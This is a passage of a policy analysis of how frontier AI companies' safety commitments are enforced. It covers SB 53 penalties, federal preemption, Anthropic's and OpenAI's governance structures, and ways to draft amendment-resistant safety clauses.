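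Even the maximum penalty would be small for a company of this size. Failing to follow a framework and misdescribing compliance are separate violations, so the two together could cost $2 million. The law doesn't specify whether each model or each day counts as a further violation. Gallagher reported in the spring that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and at that rate a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the simple model of broken promises discussed earlier, a penalty of this size would hardly change the company's decision.

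A lawsuit could still hurt a company in other ways, since the state could demand internal documents and customers would follow the case. Detecting a violation is the harder problem. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish a yearly summary of such reports, with names removed. Without audits, these employees are probably the state's best source of information about whether a company follows its framework on internal models.

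Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Gallagher concludes that auditors alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a company could easily pass an audit against a framework that commits it to little. She suggests a body with technical expertise, overseen by a government regulator, like the one that writes American accounting standards. She also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who regards the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, since the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the right safeguards. Both could be right, because a specialist body could revise its standards faster than a legislature and would still prevent a company from lowering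 them on its own.

Nobody can enforce New York's RAISE Act until it takes effect in January 2027. The Commission has had its main powers over these models only since August 2026.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The law firm DWT later wrote that the Californian and New York laws could be prime targets (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

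An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration would have to convince a court that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, or get Congress to preempt it, meaning override it with federal law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development. According to Gallagher, the White House's recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, so if Congress had adopted them, companies would have lost their duty to follow a framework and no similar duty would have replaced it.

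Other proposals would keep much of what the states have done. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. In the same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws. In its analysis of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write into national law what California, New York and Illinois had already adopted or were considering.

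Anthropic argues that Congress should not preempt state law unless it creates a federal system at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. Even then, the company wants preemption to cover only the functions that the federal government takes over, and to leave people free to sue under state law. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

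A federal version of SB 53 would apply nationwide, but if it copied SB 53's rules on amendment, companies could still weaken their frameworks just before releasing a new model and keep their strictest promises in a second document. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever Congress preempts it, so a federal law that only removed the state rules would turn the frameworks into ordinary public statements. The FTC could still act against a company that falsely claimed to follow its framework, but the company could rewrite the framework for the next model without giving California a reason.

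## Corporate structures and clauses that make promises last

SB 53 still lets a company rewrite its framework shortly before a launch, and Congress may yet override the law. A company that wants people to believe its promises can go further and let someone who gains nothing from an early release control any changes to them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual corporate structures that give such people a central role, but neither company needs their consent to change its safety framework.

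### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), the trustees in late October were Neil Shah, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. The trustees choose new members themselves.

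Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. If they proposed to weaken a testing rule a week before a launch and the trustees objected, the board could still approve the change, publish it the same day and let the launch go ahead. The trustees could then replace directors, and the new board could restore the rule, but probably only in time for a later model. The threat of removal might still make directors listen to the trustees before approving the change.

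The Trust's control of the board is also incomplete. In October, one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a change to the safety policy and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have decided the outcome. For one of the four seats, a board committee can also reject the Trust's choice and let employees vote on it, so the Trust can freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

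Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which normally lets them elect the other three directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outsiders can't fully check the Trust's position because the agreement governing it was not public as of October, as loops noted that month.

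In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust some direct powers. The Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outside reviews could partly make up for that, since the trustees would not have to judge technical evidence on their own.

The Trust has its strongest power when Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing its models' risks with those of its rivals' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve risk reports, but in this case the board and the Trust must both approve. This gives the Trust a veto when the company may be most tempted to excuse itself. But Anthropic grants these powers in a policy that the board can amend after consulting the Trust, so the board could remove them without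 the trustees' consent. They would be safer in the certificate of incorporation, which, before the listing, required the Trust's consent to convert its special share into ordinary stock.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm, which it turned into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the restructuring but chose not to after OpenAI made concessions. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counted 20 of them. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October.

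Several concessions bear on safety promises:

- When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own thresholds.
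- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be people who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes in governance. For any change that restricts the Foundation's rights over the company, the notice period is 21 days.

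None of these concessions refers to a particular model, so a new release does not weaken them. OpenAI also can't edit a signed agreement the way it edits a web page. But the concessions mostly determine who makes decisions and what they may consider. They don't require OpenAI to keep any particular safeguard, such as the promise to halt development at the Critical level.

The mission-only rule also allows directors to argue that a delay would be bad for humanity because it would let a less careful rival take the lead. This is the usual argument for relaxing a safety promise, and it is allowed because it concerns the mission. A director could not argue for releasing a model because investors expect growth.

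The committee has to decide to intervene, because under OpenAI's 2025 framework the company's leadership has the final say on releases and on changes to the framework itself. A small edit could take effect unless the committee noticed and objected. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. Together they probably satisfy the requirement for two separate directors. Many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards, and Stokel-Walker quotes the law professor Ellen Aprill, who worries that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

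OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is a reason for caution about formal powers. The directors used their authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that the directors damaged the mission they meant to protect, and that today's directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

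These criticisms are fair, but the undertakings did add an overseer whom employees and investors can't force out. An attorney general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the conditions, and doesn't need the staff's goodwill afterward.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes to the safety framework | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company's leadership, unless the Foundation's committee intervenes |
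| Who can stop a release against management's wishes | The board; the Trust too, if the case relies heavily on comparison with rivals | The board or the Foundation's committee |
| Who chooses the outsiders | The trustees | The Foundation's board |
| Who can reduce the outsiders' powers | The board, for powers in the policy; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | OpenAI, but it would need the attorneys general to agree to change its undertakings |

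### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Each company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit.

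Directors need not put the public benefit first, meet any particular standard of safety or keep a published safety policy. Courts will accept the balance they strike if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The directors could lawfully decide either way.

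The legal form therefore protects a company that wants to keep a burdensome promise but does not force it to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this protection with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, their duties to stockholders required them to accept such a high offer. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the effect on the public.

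Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Neighbours, customers and strangers cannot sue, even though directors must consider their interests. In a company worth $1 trillion, 2% of the shares would be worth $20 billion, so going public makes the minimum holding 10,000 times smaller. Anthropic's listing has therefore made such a suit much more practical. A campaign group with wealthy backers could buy enough stock to sue, but courts would still judge the directors by a lenient standard.

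A company can also give up the status. By default, Delaware requires only the board's approval and a majority of the shareholder vote, though a company's certificate of incorporation can set stricter requirements.

### Founding promises at OpenAI

In its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

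The promise concerns OpenAI's conduct, so it still applies when the company replaces its models. Its weakness is the condition that triggers it. Suppose a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI puts its own chance at 55%. The rival meets the suggested condition, but OpenAI could still say that it expects to build AGI first, or that the rival isn't careful enough. In a close race, which the promise was supposed to prevent, each leading company can make such a claim.

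OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic and Google, and does not appear to have announced that any rival met the condition. Its board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, but that followed Altman's dismissal, not a judgement about who was closer to AGI. Proving that OpenAI has broken the promise is hard because OpenAI decides whether each part of the condition is met. Despite its name, the Charter is not the legal document that establishes the company. It has no amendment procedure and assigns nobody to enforce it.

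OpenAI's other founding promise was to put its mission before profit. Not for Private Gain compares three arrangements. From 2019 to 2025, the mission took priority in all decisions. The restructuring that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 would have removed that priority and ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Since October 2025, the mission has taken priority only in safety and security decisions, and the nonprofit has kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, after talks with the two attorneys general. The promise survived in a narrower form, probably in large part because those officials had the power to object.

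Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to enforce the broader promise. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. According to the Daily Journal, his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the case, and the jury found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, Ars Technica reported in *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust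 enrichment (Fortune, 2026). Molo said he planned to appeal.

The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a binding promise. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the verdict as about timing rather than purpose, and argues that it shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Gradual change makes this harder, because a donor who sues at the first sign of a new structure may be told that nothing has happened yet, while one who waits for proof may miss the deadline. A promise to test each new model would probably be easier to enforce in this respect, because each untested release could count as a new breach.

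### Six ways to lock a promise

A company can restrict how it may change a single promise without redesigning its whole structure. Any such restriction also makes the original rule harder to correct if it turns out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. The table assumes that each restriction had applied to the three-month rule. Its last column is based on what companies have published.

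| Device | What it prevents | Effect on the move to six months | Use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from an outsider | A change that suits only the company | Anthropic would have to persuade the outsider | None found for a whole framework; Anthropic's Trust must approve outside reviewers |
| 90 days' public notice | Sudden or unannounced changes | About one more round of rushed tests | None found for frameworks; OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of some governance changes |
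| No changes shortly before a launch | Rewriting a rule for a model about to fail it | A wait until after the next launch | None found |
| Only stronger terms allowed | Gradual weakening | No change possible | Anthropic, for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons |
| A bond that the company forfeits if it breaks the promise | Breaking a promise because it is cheap to do so | Rushed tests continue, or Anthropic loses money for a sensible decision | None found |
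| A contract with an outside body | Changes by the company alone | The other party must agree and may want something in return | OpenAI, for its undertakings to California |

A ban on amendments before a launch is hard to apply when launches are frequent. Anthropic averaged 63 days between launches, so a ban covering the 60 days before each one would typically have left three days for amendments, and a 90-day ban would have left none.

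Tying each model to the rules in force when its training began would be more practical. The company could then amend its policy at any time, but it could not relax a rule for a model after seeing that model's results. A rule with a serious mistake would still apply to any model already in training, so this approach needs an exception that someone outside the company controls.

A rule that allows only stronger terms works best for a simple minimum, such as the strength of a filter, and works badly when a change has both advantages and disadvantages. Anthropic's decision to drop predefined tests, for example, made it easier to look for new dangers but gave outsiders less to check. Someone has to decide whether such a change makes the terms stronger or weaker, and the rule achieves little if the company decides.

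The earlier model of broken promises gives a rough size for a bond. If a bond, *B*, replaces the legal penalty and the company has a chance *p* of losing it after a breach, the expected loss must at least cover the gap between the cost of keeping the promise, *C*, and the damage to the company's reputation, *R*:

*B* ≥ (*C* − *R*) / *p*.

For the fourth generation in that example, where *C* was $300 million and *R* was $60 million, a 50% chance of losing the bond would require a bond of at least $480 million. If a breach were so easy to prove that the company was certain to lose the bond, $240 million would be enough. Clear wording therefore reduces the bond required. A forfeited bond should go to someone who has no part in deciding whether the company broke its promise, because otherwise the judge would profit from finding a breach.

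All six devices need to cover the amendment rule itself. If a policy requires 90 days' notice for changes, but the company can delete that requirement without notice, it can then weaken the policy immediately. Anthropic's promise to maintain "equally or more robust" safeguards has this gap, since the board could amend the promise too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company may accept a strict rule only if its rivals do too. Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments of this kind. Two require Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards. They apply only above the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has now declared met, so they may soon matter in practice.

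The third commitment applies at any level of capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, and could introduce it at a similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. For example, if the system OpenAI built to monitor Astra reduced the relevant risks much better than Anthropic's own monitoring, and Anthropic could build an equivalent for about the same cost, it would have to try. It would not necessarily have to delay a release while it did so. GovAI's assessment welcomed this commitment because it could encourage companies to compete on safety.

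GovAI also points out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards that it could lower, and now starts with more modest ones that it may have to raise. With perfect information, the two approaches could lead to similar results, but the starting point matters whenever Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic will often be uncertain, because one of the duties to delay depends on the safeguards of every relevant rival. Suppose four companies are close to having a model above the threshold, and Anthropic is 90% sure that each has strong safeguards. If its estimates are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four do (0.9⁴). To be 90% sure about all four, it would have to be more than 97% sure about each. Rivals also keep much of the relevant evidence secret, such as how they protect their weights or use models internally.

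Conditional promises can also leave every company waiting for another to act. Suppose two companies each promise to adopt strong safeguards if the other does. Both keep their word if they both adopt the safeguards, but also if neither does. A company breaks its promise only if it knows the other has adopted them and still doesn't do so itself. If neither can see what the other is doing, a company without safeguards can say it lacked strong evidence that the other had them.

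One company has to act first, or an outsider has to tell each company what the others are doing. Anthropic says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations", or evidence others can check, that it takes safety seriously. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Outside evaluators working inside every leading company could supply much of the missing evidence if they could share their conclusions with competitors. The auditors promised in the September 2026 accord may not do this, because they are supposed to report to each company's own board.

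### Redrafting a weak clause

Suppose a company publishes this promise: "We intend to have outside experts test our most advanced models before major releases." It resembles many real pledges. The company could avoid it in several ways, but five changes would make that much harder.

**Models covered.** "Outside experts will test every general-purpose model before we give customers access to it or let staff use it outside isolated test environments." This wording replaces an intention to test with a promise to do so. The company can no longer avoid testing by saying that a model isn't its most advanced or that a release isn't major, and it can't use an untested model internally for months. But the clause also requires a full test for every trivial update.

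A baseline clause could read: "A new version is exempt if we have not weakened its safeguards and it scores less than five points above the last fully tested version on every biology and cybersecurity test in the annex, using the best tools and the largest computing budget available to any user." Small gains add up, as under Anthropic's old fourfold rule, because each version is compared with the last fully tested one. If each update adds three points, the first is exempt but the second needs a test. The words about tools and computing budgets cover a new setting like Deep Think, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

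The trigger clause reads, "If the experts cannot rule out that a model would significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, we will not release it or use it internally until they confirm that its safeguards meet the standard in the annex." The original promise required a test but allowed the company to ignore the result. This version attaches a consequence to the result and settles in advance who bears the burden of proof. It also requires the company to write its safeguard standard before the standard is needed, which OpenAI had not publicly done when Astra reached the Critical level.

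**Amendment.** "We may strengthen this clause at any time. To weaken any part of it, including this paragraph and the annex, we must get our independent trustees' consent and give 90 days' public notice. The weaker text will apply only to models whose training begins after the notice period. The trustees decide whether a change weakens the clause, and may suspend a harmful requirement for up to 30 days if they publish their reasons." The suspension allows for mistakes in the requirements. If one of the biology tests were faulty, for example, the company would not have to hold back a harmless model during the notice period.

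The commitment should say who can enforce it, for example: "This clause is part of our safety framework under California law and of our contracts with business customers. The trustees must approve our choice of experts, who may publish whether we have complied." California's attorney general could then seek a penalty for a breach, and a customer could sue for its losses. The state's maximum penalty is small, so a bond would add a stronger deterrent. The trustees should approve the choice of experts because the company pays the experts and might otherwise pick lenient ones. The company should also put the trustees' right of consent in its certificate of incorporation, and require their agreement to remove it, so that the board can't take it away by rewriting the policy.

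Under the redrafted clause, the company that changed "will" to "may" on day 0 and released an untested model on day 10 would first have had to persuade the trustees. If they agreed on day 0, the notice period would end on day 90, so the model planned for day 10 would still need its test. A model that began training on day 91 and took three months to train could be released under the weaker rule around day 180.
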